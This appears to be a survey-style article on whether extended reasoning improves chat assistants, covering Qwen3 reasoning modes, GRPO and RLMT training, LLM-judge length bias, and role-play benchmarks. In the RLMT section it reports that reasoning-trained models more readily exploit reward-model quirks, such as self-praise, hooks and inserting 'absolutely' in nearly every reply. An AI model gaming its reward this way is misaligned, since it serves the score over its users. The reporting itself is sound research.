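# Does extended reasoning help or hurt chat assistants?

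## What extended reasoning is and how conversation is judged

Extended reasoning is text that a language model writes for itself before it replies to a user. Developers also call it thinking, or long chain of thought. It became known for large gains in mathematics and programming. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model that anyone can download, averaged 63.1% on three sets of competition mathematics problems with extended reasoning and 19.3% without it.

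In ordinary conversation, requests for advice, sympathy or a quick explanation have no answer key, and a reply can fail for reasons unrelated to logic. It is unclear whether extended reasoning helps with these requests, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a good reply.

### How a reasoning mode works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In extended reasoning, the model first writes inside a marked block, where it may restate the request, try an approach, drop it and check a detail. It then closes the block and writes the visible answer. The same network produces both parts, and the reasoning affects the answer because it is part of the text the model is continuing.

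Some models have a reasoning mode, a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. Researchers often use the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba released in April 2025, because they can download the models and change the setting themselves. To turn reasoning off, the software begins the model's turn with an empty thinking block, which is a start marker followed directly by an end marker. The text then looks as if the reasoning has already finished, and the model has been trained to go straight to the answer from there. Users can also switch modes by typing a short flag into a message, and the model follows the most recent flag. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a middle setting, in which the user limits the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that limit, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short, and the model answers from what it has written so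 far. The developers did not train the model to do this, but it could do so once it had learned both modes.

Other models decide how long to reason, and in conversation they may decide not to reason at all. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to supply the next turn in transcripts of recorded interviews. When the model set its own reasoning budget in a pilot test, it used no reasoning tokens, so the researchers had to fix the budget at 1,024 tokens to have anything to compare. Continuing a transcript is not quite the same as chatting, but the result suggests that an experiment that forces a model to reason about small talk may be testing something users seldom encounter.

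### How developers train it

The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of training after they had learned to predict text. In the first, the developers fine-tuned them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. They removed any problem whose answer they could not easily check, including requests to write general text.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers came next. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires answers that a program can mark, so it can't be used in the same way for a task like writing a condolence message. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The Qwen developers used only 3,995 problems, and over 170 training steps the largest model's score on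 a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that the reward in such training usually shows only whether an attempt was right or wrong, not how to fix a failed one.

In the third stage, the developers merged the two modes by fine-tuning the model on examples with and without reasoning. The examples with reasoning came from the checkable problems of the first stage, while those without it also covered creative writing, role-play and question answering. This stage therefore trained the model on its more conversational tasks with reasoning off.

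The last training stage included conversation again, among more than 20 tasks. For open-ended requests, the developers used a reward model, which learns from human choices between replies and then gives any new reply a single score. They said they wanted to make the experience more natural and satisfying for the user. For other tasks, they based rewards on rules and reference answers. The smaller Qwen3 models skipped most of this training and learned both modes by imitating the large ones.

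A reasoning model has usually learned to reason by training on problems with right answers, then learned to please people at a later stage, from a model that predicts their preferences. If its conversation seems stilted, there are at least two possible causes, the reasoning itself and the training that produced it.

### Correct and still unnatural

Four terms recur in this research, and replies have some of these qualities without the others more often than one might expect. Fluency is how smooth and error-free the wording is. Naturalness is how much a reply reads like something a person would say at that point in the conversation. Helpfulness is how well it gives users what they came for. Empathy means that the reply shows an understanding of what the user feels and responds appropriately.

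Empathy is the hardest of these to define. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, broke emotional support into behaviours that a judge can score from 1 to 10, including naming the user's feeling accurately, matching its intensity, and holding back advice when the user wants to be heard. The last of these, which they call advice restraint, conflicts with the usual idea of helpfulness because even excellent advice scores low if it comes at the wrong moment.

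A reply can also be accurate and fluent but wrong for its place in the conversation. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what family resemblance means in Wittgenstein's philosophy. The assistant explains in one sentence that such concepts rest on overlapping similarities and have no strict definition. The user writes "Got it." A natural reply is a brief acknowledgement, such as "Glad to help clarify!" The unnatural reply begins "In other words" and explains family resemblance again. Its content is correct, but a person would have noticed that the user had just closed the topic.

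NC-Bench tests such moments using patterns from conversation analysis, the study of how people manage talk. Seven models were asked to write the next turn. When the user closed a topic, the models responded suitably 75.2% of the time, and in four out of five failures they carried on explaining. When the user asked them to repeat themselves, only 21.2% of replies did so, and most of the rest offered a paraphrase. NC-Bench did not compare reasoning modes, so its results are better read as a baseline. Over-explaining is already common among chat models, so a researcher who finds it in a reasoning model still has to show that the reasoning caused it.

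### Three instruments and their faults

Human raters are the obvious judges of whether a reply sounds human, but it is unclear what researchers should ask them. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, complain that naturalness remains vague, and they cite the common criterion of whether a native speaker could have produced the utterance. That criterion offers little guidance, because the second lecture on family resemblance would easily pass it.

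Raters also disagree about the quality of conversation. Huang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that agreement stays low even with 100 ratings per item, and put its practical ceiling at a correlation of about 0.45. Ratings vary with the raters' identity and culture, so collecting more ratings does not average the differences away. According to a figure they cite, only about 5% of human evaluations in language research are repeatable.

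Length may also affect how conversation is judged. In the study by De Timmerman and colleagues, a single linguist compared 200 pairs of generated turns, called 62 of them ties, and chose the longer turn in 72% of the other 138. The longer turns may really have been better, or a few extra words may have made them feel more conversational. We can't tell which, because the study had only one rater and didn't control for length.

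An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares replies in place of a person. It is cheap and looks consistent, but ratings can vary widely between judges. When Huang and colleagues ran the same judge twice, the noise between runs was 0.095; between judges from different model families, it was 1.439, about 15 times as large. Running one judge repeatedly therefore gives a precise measure of that judge's ratings but little information about how other judges would rate the same replies.

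Like people, LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and their bias may be stronger. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. When GPT-4 judged two answers of similar quality, it tended to favour the longer one. In one set of tests it did so even when the longer answer was wrong and the shorter one was right. Reward models can learn the same bias from human choices, so it can affect both how a developer trains an assistant and how a researcher grades it. Researchers usually correct for length by computing a length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model of the judge's choices with length as one of the factors, then remove that factor and recalculate who wins. The corrected rankings agree better with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous replies.

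LLM judges do better with narrower questions. In NC-Bench, the judge labels what kind of action a reply performs, such as an answer, a paraphrase or an acknowledgement, rather than rating its naturalness. Fixed rules then decide whether that action suits the moment. The resulting verdicts matched a human annotator's with a kappa of 0.899, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That result rests on a single annotator, but agreement was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared their panel of judges with ratings from participants in real support conversations. The correlation was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that treats tied scores more strictly. LLM judges seem fairly good at recognising what a reply does, but much worse at judging how it felt to receive.

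Automatic metrics dispense with judgement and compute a number. Each captures a sliver of the matter:

| Metric | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| YapScore (Borisov and colleagues) | Characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, with a floor of zero | Correctness and tone; an empty reply gets a perfect zero |
| Self-BLEU (De Timmerman and colleagues) | Overlap in wording among many replies to the same prompt | Whether any of the replies fits the conversation |
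| Main-point preference (Kim and Misra) | How often a reply to a sentence's main point is more probable than a reply to its aside | Anything beyond one turn and one sentence pattern |

The last of these measures whether a model assigns higher probability to replies about a sentence's main point than to replies about an aside. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous," the fame is the main point and the pasta is an aside. People normally respond to the main point. Kim and Misra split such a sentence in two and have a model write several replies to each half. They then restore the full sentence and calculate the log probability that the model assigns to each reply after it, averaged per token so that length does not decide the result. The score is the share of pairs in which the reply about the fame has the higher average. The method is a clever way to avoid raters and makes a vague notion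 exact, but it covers very little of what people mean by "natural."

### Why the same model belongs on both sides

A cross-model comparison tests a reasoning model against a different model without reasoning. The two usually also differ in age, size, training data and the preferences of the company that made them, and any of these could explain why one chats worse. A same-model comparison runs one model with reasoning on and then off, which removes most of these other explanations.

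The choice of comparison can change the answer. Huang and colleagues at first believed that reasoning hurt advice restraint, because three reasoning models scored roughly two to three points below their chat-oriented relatives. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4. The researchers withdrew that claim after switching reasoning on and off within 11 models. With reasoning on, three models got significantly better and none got significantly worse. The average change was +0.17 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

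The interview experiment also shows how comparing different models can mislead about the effect of reasoning on conversation. GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason, beat Gemini with reasoning on in 72% of their pairings, counting ties as half. But Gemini with reasoning on beat Gemini with it off in 61% of theirs, though that result was not statistically significant.

Clean comparisons are not always available. In July 2025 Qwen announced a return to separate models for reasoning and for direct answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April design. Comparing the two new models means comparing different models, even though they look like two settings of one product.

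Even when the same model is tested with and without reasoning, the average difference can be small while many individual results change. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, gave five Qwen3 models 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas, and changed only the reasoning setting. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts passed by just 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts flipped between pass and fail, some in each direction.

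Length also confounds the comparison, because reasoning changes how long the visible answer is. On instructions that demand an exact form, reasoning lowered scores by 8.5 points overall, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points among pairs of answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar treats this as a check rather than proof of cause, since matching by length discards the cases where reasoning changed the length most. In conversation, judges reward length, so a study that doesn't control for it may attribute to reasoning gains that came from slightly longer answers.

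Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off measures the effect of the switch, which is close to the effect of reasoning but not identical to it. Qwen3's developers trained the two modes on different material, and a researcher cannot undo that. The developers also used different sampling settings in their own tests, penalising repetition throughout with reasoning off but only on writing tests with it on, though a researcher can equalise these settings. In addition, some models go on reasoning in the visible answer after a user has turned reasoning off.

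Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from this kind of evidence. One is that reasoning improves chat, because a model that plans its reply can better account for what the user needs, especially if a reward model guided the planning during training. Another is that deliberation makes replies stilted, so that they read like analysis rather than conversation. The third is that reasoning barely changes how a conversation feels, because training has fixed the model's manner before anyone turns reasoning on.

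## The view that reasoning improves chat

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) argue that language models should benefit from planning before they write, as people often do. Someone drafting an essay outline or a week's meals, for example, decides what to include and tries out an order, then revises it before showing anyone. The paper argues that existing reasoning models fall short at chat because they were trained on the wrong problems.

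Models that learned to reason mainly on mathematics chat badly. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, a score of 0 means a model's replies are about as good as GPT-4's. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 scored −29.8, while Alibaba's ordinary chat model of similar size scored 22.2. This comparison is between different models, and it fits two explanations. Reasoning may be useless in chat, or practice on mathematics may teach a kind of reasoning that doesn't carry over. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the second explanation by training models to reason about ordinary requests.

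### Scoring the reply and ignoring the reasoning

Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), combines the private reasoning of mathematical training with the reward model of chat training.

The small models in the study did not write private reasoning by default, so the researchers first taught them the format. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a plan and then a reply for about 6,000 prompts, and fine-tuned the small models on the results. In other runs, which they call "zero" training, they skipped this step and used a template to instruct a base model (one trained only to predict text) to plan first.

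For the reinforcement learning they used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The model writes its reasoning and then its reply. Software removes the reasoning and passes the prompt and the reply to a reward model. Training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(x,y)\,\bigr],\qquad x\sim\mathcal{X},\quad z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\quad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)$$

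where $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{X}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $z$ is the reasoning, $y$ is the reply and $r$ is the reward model's score. In words, training looks for the weights that give replies the highest average score. The model has to produce $z$, but $z$ does not appear inside $r$, so the reasoning matters only through the reply that follows it. Ordinary training on human preferences has the same form without $z$. Mathematical training keeps $z$ and replaces $r$ with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

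The researchers also tried scoring the reasoning and the reply together, and the model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had learned from finished replies, so it probably had little basis for grading unpolished reasoning.

### One update with four replies

The best results came with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of its group. RLMT used groups of eight, but four replies are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a user asks for a week of cheap vegetarian dinners, and the model produces these attempts, with invented scores:

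| Reply | Reasoning before it | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists ingredients that several dinners can share, then picks dishes | 18 | +8 |
| B | Picks seven dishes, then estimates the cost | 10 | 0 |
| C | Restates the request and starts writing | 8 | −2 |
| D | Plans around tinned fish, forgetting "vegetarian" | 4 | −6 |

The average score is 10, and each reply's advantage is its distance from that average:

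$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

with $K=4$ here. The update then changes the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability the model now gives to attempt $i$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. It starts at 1. Raising the probability of A increases the sum, and so does lowering the probability of C and D, while B has no direct effect. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, A contributes at most 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, so raising its probability by more than 20% gains nothing. Cutting D's probability by more than 20% gains nothing either. The last term is a small penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model.

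The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning. Listing shared ingredients therefore becomes more likely, even though the reward model's input did not include the list. Any pointless sentence in A's reasoning receives the same advantage. Training can favor useful habits over pointless ones only because the useful ones precede good replies more often over thousands of samples.

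*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is about 5.1, so A's advantage becomes 1.57 and D's becomes −1.18. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when the scores in a group hardly vary, this division magnifies their differences. That could matter in conversation, where four acceptable answers to "thanks!" might score 10.1, 10, 10 and 9.9. After the division, the first would get nearly as strong a push as the good dinner plan. The formula that Bhaskar and colleagues give subtracts the average without dividing, so that push would be tiny.

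### Gains over models trained without reasoning

For every RLMT model, the researchers trained a counterpart without reasoning, using the same starting point, prompts, reward model and algorithm. The counterpart's warm-up examples were Gemini's replies with the plans deleted. This comparison is much better controlled than the usual one between different models. The two models still end up with different weights, however, and the comparison measures the effect of training with reasoning rather than of turning reasoning on. One advantage over testing Qwen3's reasoning mode is that both models were trained on the same prompts.

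The main results, with scores for the counterpart first and the RLMT model second, were:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | ArenaHardV2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7 → 52.3 | 33.2 → 38.1 | 16.3 → 15.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0 → 54.0 | 28.9 → 31.0 | 13.1 → 19.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.6 → 58.7 | 42.0 → 50.4 | 19.9 → 22.9 | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.6 → 50.5 | 37.4 → 46.3 | 16.3 → 20.8 | +7.4 |
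| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm-up | 29.8 → 34.0 | −4.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 5.6 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm-up | 48.4 → 54.0 | 13.4 → 22.2 | 8.8 → 10.8 | +5.5 |

AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 measure how often an LLM judge prefers a model's replies to reference replies. Bhaskar and colleagues report gains of 3 to 7 points on the three benchmarks, and reasoning scored lower in only one of the 18 comparisons in the table. The advantage also held with a different reward model. It was less reliable with PPO, an older training algorithm, under which the warmed-up Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.2 both with and without reasoning.

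Most of the improvement came from the reward model, however. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 10.1 on the three chat benchmarks. Training with the reward model but without reasoning raised its average to 35.8, while RLMT, which includes reasoning, raised it to 44.0. Reasoning accounts for about a quarter of the rise from 10.1 to 44.0. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also report a large gain from a reward model, without a private reasoning block. They trained a small Qwen base model on 5,000 open-ended prompts and used a reward model to score everything it wrote. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval2 rose from 4.3% to 61.2%, whereas the same amount of training on checkable mathematics raised it to only 29.9%.

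All three chat benchmarks use LLM judges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a small human test. For each of 50 WildBench prompts, they blindly ranked replies from the RLMT version of Llama-3.1-8B, its counterpart, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The RLMT model beat its counterpart on 62% of prompts and the larger model on 60%. These results agree with the LLM judges' verdicts, but 62% is only 31 of 50 prompts, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

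An earlier experiment by another group found gains of about the same size, which supports the result more convincingly than the human ranking does. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, used a different algorithm and a different Llama model, but it also hid the reasoning from the judge and trained a comparison model that replied directly. The best version with reasoning won 52.5% of AlpacaEval2 comparisons, against 48.4% for the best direct version. On an earlier edition of Arena-Hard, the figures were 37.3% and 33.0%.

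### What the models write before replying

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare their best model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. After the warm-up alone, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and then follow a checklist. After RLMT, it more often began with the user's constraints and the relevant subtopics, grouped ideas into themes, and only then planned the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. In one example, a request for a thread of tweets, the model mapped out the constraints, planned how the thread would progress, checked the plan against its list and noted what to fix.

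These are sensible habits for a writer, and the reward model never scored them directly, but they may depend on the training mix. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) shows two samples of reasoning from a model trained on mathematics, chat and instruction-following together, and reports that neither contains clear step-by-step planning.

The reasoning was short, averaging about 260 tokens. When the researchers cut it off at 127 tokens, the warmed-up Llama-3.1-8B's chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the counterpart that never reasoned. When they prompted the model to keep reasoning past 512 tokens, its average rose to 37.5. The model seems to rely on its plans and to do worse with an unfinished plan than with none.

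Prompting a model to think before it replies doesn't produce the same benefit if the model hasn't been trained to reason in chat. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 42.0 on AlpacaEval2 when it answered directly and 21.8 when a system prompt told it to think first. *Thinking LLMs* reports a similar drop, from 24.9% to 17.3%, for its starting model. In that experiment, reasoning still trailed direct replies after one round of training and overtook them only after two or three.

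### Newer models with reasoning on and off

The RLMT models are small and now old. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a testing toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provides same-model comparisons for two newer models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. It puts seven existing sets of multi-turn dialogues into one format and converts their scores to a common scale.

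| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma, off → on | Qwen, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Memory of long conversations | 66.36 → 67.91 | 66.80 → 69.08 |
| MathChat | Mathematics over several turns | 73.11 → 76.53 | 76.81 → 78.01 |
| MemoryCode | Coding with scattered instructions | 44.91 → 45.83 | 26.39 → 22.09 |
| MT-Bench-101 | General chat skills | 92.62 → 92.64 | 93.43 → 94.96 |
| PersonaMem | Use of a user's profile | 79.29 → 79.46 | 65.37 → 72.50 |
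| Multi-IF | Exact instructions over several turns | 74.95 → 73.48 | 67.21 → 51.46 |
| SafeDialBench | Resisting attempts to elicit harmful replies | 51.64 → 55.21 | 61.29 → 76.06 |
| Average | | 68.98 → 70.15 | 65.33 → 66.31 |

Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks, and the averages rose by about one point. The largest gain was in safety, where Qwen improved by almost 15 points. On MT-Bench-101, the benchmark closest to general conversation, Gemma's score hardly changed and Qwen's rose by 1.5 points, but both models were already scoring near the maximum.

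Qwen's loss of nearly 16 points on Multi-IF is harder to explain. On Senthil Kumar's single prompts, reasoning lowered Qwen3 models' scores by at most 3.5 points. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since UniDial-EvalKit gives each dialogue the score of its worst turn. The token limit may also have contributed. With reasoning on, each turn could use 4,096 tokens for the reasoning and the reply together, so a model that reasoned for too long would have had its reply cut short. The toolkit's main tests limited every model to 1,024 tokens per turn on all the benchmarks except MemoryCode, and four of the five models that reasoned scored between 26 and 34 on Multi-IF. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75 and 65 without reasoning. This pattern looks a lot like truncation, but confirming that would require a count of unfinished replies.

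Reasoning also made the models write much more. Gemma's average output rose from 344 tokens per turn to roughly 1,270, or 3.7 times as many, and Qwen's rose from 372 to roughly 2,050, or 5.5 times as many. Qwen's average score rose by one point.

The gains look larger when a conversation has a definite goal. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared direct replies with replies after reasoning in a guessing game, a simulated medical consultation and a task in which the model asks questions to find out what a user wants. Reasoning improved accuracy for all four models on all three tasks. In the consultation, Qwen3.6-27B reached the right diagnosis in 46.7% of cases with reasoning and 35.5% without. Choosing the next question requires planning, so these results support the argument from human planning.

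### Whether longer replies explain the gains

LLM judges favour long answers, and reinforcement learning tends to lengthen them. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier work that traced much of the reward gained in preference training to longer responses. GRPO itself may also lengthen responses. DeepSeekMath's version averages its objective over the tokens of each response, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division by length as a source of bias. It favours shorter responses among the good ones, but penalises bad responses less per token when they are longer.

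Length probably doesn't explain the RLMT gains, because replies also grew longer in the models trained without reasoning. During reinforcement learning, replies from the warmed-up Llama-3.1-8B lengthened by 170 words with reasoning and 166 without. Those figures cover one pair of models and measure growth rather than final length, but the researchers also saw no significant difference in length between the two models' replies when they ranked them by hand. AlpacaEval2 corrects for length, and ArenaHardV2 corrects for length and formatting. WildBench relies on a checklist for each request, which protects less against length bias. *Thinking LLMs* penalized long replies during training and still reported a gain.

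Other habits that can raise a reward model's scores did differ. The share of replies ending in a hook, such as an offer to say more, rose by 23 percentage points with reasoning and 18 without. Self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22 points with reasoning and 11 without. The reasoning model, however, added fewer than half as many bullet points. The researchers also tested giving extra reward for any reply containing the word "absolutely." After 70 steps, 96% of the reasoning model's replies contained it, compared with 19% of the counterpart's, though by step 100 both models used it almost every time. Reasoning appears to help a model find whatever earns a high score. This benefits users when the score favours a well-organised meal plan, but few people would enjoy an assistant that keeps praising its own answers.

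### Requests and small talk

The main evidence for this view comes from benchmarks made up of difficult requests. WildBench collects challenging tasks from real users, and ArenaHardV2 contains hard queries, many of them about mathematics and code. Good answers to these prompts are thorough, and planning helps a writer be thorough. The benchmarks include little small talk or role-play, and critics of reasoning report losses in role-play. The judges compare whole answers for quality and are not asked about naturalness. A reply to a user who says "Got it" to close a topic needs little planning, since there are few constraints to list and no sections to arrange.

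*Thinking LLMs* includes an example of how planning can lengthen the answer to a simple question. A user asks which dog breed is smallest. In its reasoning, the trained model drafts a short answer naming the Chihuahua, with its weight and height. It then writes that it is "not entirely satisfied" and considers adding interesting facts to make the reply more engaging. The user receives a headline followed by a paragraph on kennel clubs, teacup varieties and big personalities. A judge comparing written answers might well prefer this to a one-word reply, but a friend would have just named the breed.

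Training may partly correct for this. The models in *Thinking LLMs* learned to shorten their reasoning without being directly told to. Conversation was among the categories where they reasoned least, well below research and creative writing, as one would expect if planning helps less in conversation.

Reasoning also delays the reply, which written benchmarks don't measure. Wang and colleagues, who exclude chitchat from their study, note that people usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns and find pauses of more than four seconds awkward. Assuming that a model writes 100 tokens a second, they found that reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's delay from 0.22 to 2.56 seconds per turn in a simulated consultation. At that speed, the average Qwen turn in UniDial-EvalKit would take about 20 seconds to finish with reasoning on and less than four with it off.

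## The view that deliberation makes replies stilted

A model that reasons before it replies has to move, within one stretch of text, from analysis to talk. Critics of reasoning in chat think the analysis spoils the talk. Their argument has three premises:

- Reasoning text is formal and structured. The model restates the request, splits it into parts and checks each one.
- The reply takes on the register of the reasoning, and its concentration on getting a task done, because the model is continuing a single document.
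- Conversation needs neither. People mostly answer each other briefly and loosely, with an eye on the other person's mood.

If all three hold, reasoning makes a reply worse as conversation, even when it makes the content more accurate.

It is doubtful that the dryness of a model's reasoning carries over to its replies. A person can plan a wedding toast in bullet points and still deliver it warmly, and a reasoning model has learned from many examples in which a marker ends the reasoning and a reply in a different style follows. The model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained to reason used fewer bullet points in its replies than its non-reasoning counterpart did.

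Carry-over can also mean two things. The reply may take on the register of the reasoning and sound like a report, or it may keep the focus of the reasoning and miss what the user needed, even if it sounds natural. Only the carry-over of register makes a reply stilted in the ordinary sense, but most of the evidence critics cite concerns focus.

### The jam experiment

The argument has a famous precedent in a study of people. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before giving their ratings, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of students who wrote about their majors correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons, according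 to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than the control group's. The two exercises seemed to do harm in different ways. Looking for reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, such as a jam's chunkiness, perhaps because they are easy to put into words. Evaluating many attributes makes people's judgements more moderate, so the options start to look alike.

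A chat model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a tired parent asks whether it is normal to dread bedtime. While reasoning, the model may list sleep schedules and the causes of tantrums because they are easy to list, then fill its reply with them when it should have begun with sympathy. The problem would be the reply's focus rather than stilted wording, and the jam experiment gives no evidence that the students who analysed their reasons began to speak more stiffly.

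The precedent is also weaker than its fame suggests. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so interference with their memory of the taste may have caused part of the effect. The MIT Press Reader notes that students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, though only five students did this. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might be better informed. Their case for harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons.

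Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested language models on six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people worse, with and without a prompt to think step by step. In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed. The paper's most quoted figure, a loss of 36.3 points, compares two different models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

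Reasoning also hurt all six vision models on a test of recognising faces, and it slowed every model in learning labels that had exceptions. Results were mixed on the other three kinds of task. The one most like the jam experiment involves choosing between options with many features, and reasoning improved the models' performance on it. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that people do badly at this task because they run out of working memory, which a model with a long context does not. Deliberation may not actually make people worse at such choices, however. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which people who deliberated did as well as people who were distracted.

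None of the six tasks was a conversation, so we need other evidence to know whether reasoning makes a model worse at talking to people. The paper does show that reasoning can make a model worse at some tasks, which was a useful corrective in 2024 to the habit of turning reasoning on for everything.

### Losing the character's voice

Role-play is a good test for stiffness because a reply with the right content in the wrong voice has failed. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 17 models on six role-playing benchmarks. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step. This compares each model with itself, though it tests a prompt rather than a reasoning mode.

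| Benchmark | What the model does | Scoring | Usual effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Picks a character's motive from a list | Accuracy | Worse |
| SocialBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about a character and recalls details of conversations | Accuracy and exact match | Worse |
| HPD | Writes lines for Harry Potter | Word overlap with a reference | Worse |
| CharacterEval | Writes Chinese dialogue for 77 characters | Reward model, 12 qualities | Worse |
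| InCharacter | Answers a personality questionnaire in character | LLM judge | Better |
| RoleBench | Answers questions in character | Word overlap with a reference | Better |

The clearest loss was on CroSS-MR, where reasoning lowered the scores of 16 of the 17 models and the average fell from 52.5% to 42.8%. But the test is multiple choice, so stiff wording can't lower a model's score. The same is true of SocialBench, where the model either picks an option or has to reproduce particular facts. These losses suggest that reasoning led models to misjudge characters, not that it made their replies stilted.

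CharacterEval is more informative, because its reward model scores human-likeness and fluency separately. With reasoning, human-likeness fell in 12 models and rose in five. GPT-4 Turbo went from 2.78 to 2.51 and Qwen2.5-7B from 3.11 to 2.75. Fluency also fell in 12 of the 17. Most of the changes were small, and one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained so much in human-likeness (from 2.41 to 3.69) that the average across all 17 hardly changed. Without that model, the average drop was about 0.1. This is the study's most direct evidence that reasoning makes dialogue less human, as the critics expect, but the effect is slight and the scores come from a reward model rather than from readers.

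Feng and colleagues propose two causes. The first, "attention diversion", is that a model which has to reason and play a character at the same time gives less attention to the character. The second, "linguistic style drift", is that the reply takes on the logical, formal style of the reasoning when the character needs something vivid. These causes closely match the critics' claims about focus and register, which often come from this paper.

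The evidence for why reasoning lowered scores is weaker than the evidence that it did. From each benchmark, the researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had lowered the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They do not report how many cases showed each problem. They also looked only at failures, which leaves open whether the same drift appears just as often in replies that reasoning improved.

Their own example is a little awkward for the theory. Someone tells Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, that his boat has been stolen. When GPT-4 Turbo answers directly, it has him say that the boat is "temporarily misplaced", and adds "mate" and "savvy". When it reasons first, it has him say that the ship has gone on a little adventure without him and that he will steal her back. The direct reply is funnier and closer to the films, but the reasoned one isn't formal, even though it has lost the catchphrases.

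Feng and colleagues also tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output. The smaller ones scored 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on human-likeness than ordinary chat models of the same family and size. However, these comparisons are between different models, and another of the seven, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 3.21, well above GPT-4 Turbo's 2.78.

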